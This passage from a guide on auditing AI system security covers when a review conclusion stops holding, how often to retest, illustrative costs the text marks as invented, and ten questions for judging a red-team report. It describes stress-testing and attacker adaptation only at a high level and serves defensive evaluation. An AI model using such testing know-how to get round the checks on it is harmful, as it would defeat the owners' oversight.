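Disconnecting the cable a week later doesn't automatically make the old conclusion valid again, because someone may have copied the model in the meantime. The factory needs either reliable logs showing that nobody did or a new review in which the reviewers assume the attacker has a copy. The original report should have said that its conclusion held only while the network was isolated, so that the manager who approved the connection knew it would invalidate the conclusion.

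### How often to test again

Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a system as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and review releases and serious incidents as they happened. Automated tests would continuously monitor settings and the system's behaviour.

The costs below are invented. They are based on the consultancy paying a security firm $2,000 a day, and they exclude computing and the consultancy's own staff time.

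| | Annual review | Review after each major change | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Ten days on the whole system | Two days on the affected parts, four times a year | Automatic checks of the settings and nightly reruns of old attacks |
| Cost | $20,000 a year | $16,000 a year | $10,000 to set up, then $12,000 a year |
| What it misses | Changes between reviews, which go untested for six months on average | Gradual changes, and changes nobody reports | New kinds of attack, and mistakes by staff |

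Continuous testing can also create false confidence if engineers tune a filter to the attacks that the tests repeat. Automated alerts can be false alarms, and Owotogbe and colleagues advise checking an alert before treating it as evidence that robustness has declined.

The consultancy could begin with an hourly script that checks whether the assistant can send files outside the firm, which costs very little and covers the condition that matters most. It could then add a short review after each major change and a full one every year. The inspection classifier changes rarely, so if it stays isolated, a review after each change and a full one every two years might be enough. The malware detector needs continuous testing because attackers can work on it every day. If a law or contract sets a review interval, the owner should treat it as a minimum.

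### Ten questions to ask about someone else's report

| Question | Answer that should cause doubt |
|---|---|
| What claim did the reviewer test? | "The security of the system", with no pass mark |
| Is the tested version, with its settings, the one you will use? | Only a product name, or safeguards that your version lacks |
| Who attacked it, and who chose and paid them? | "Independent experts", with no names or financial ties |
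| What access did the reviewer ask for and not get? | Nothing about access, or a refusal without a reason |
| Did the attackers adapt, and how long did they have? | A fixed list of attacks, or "extensive testing" |
| What counted as an attempt and as a success? | A percentage with no definitions |
| If nothing worked, could the same attackers break a weaker system? | Nobody checked |
| Who retested the fixes, and with which attacks? | The developer alone, or only the old attacks |
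| What risk remains, and who accepted it? | "None", or no named person |
| What would end the conclusion, and has it happened? | No conditions, or only an expiry date |

A reader short of time should start with the claim, the version and the conditions, because a problem with any of these may mean the report doesn't apply to their system. Other gaps may have innocent explanations, and the supplier can often fill them with a log or a letter from the reviewer. If the supplier won't let the reviewer answer questions, the buyer should treat the missing facts as unfavourable.
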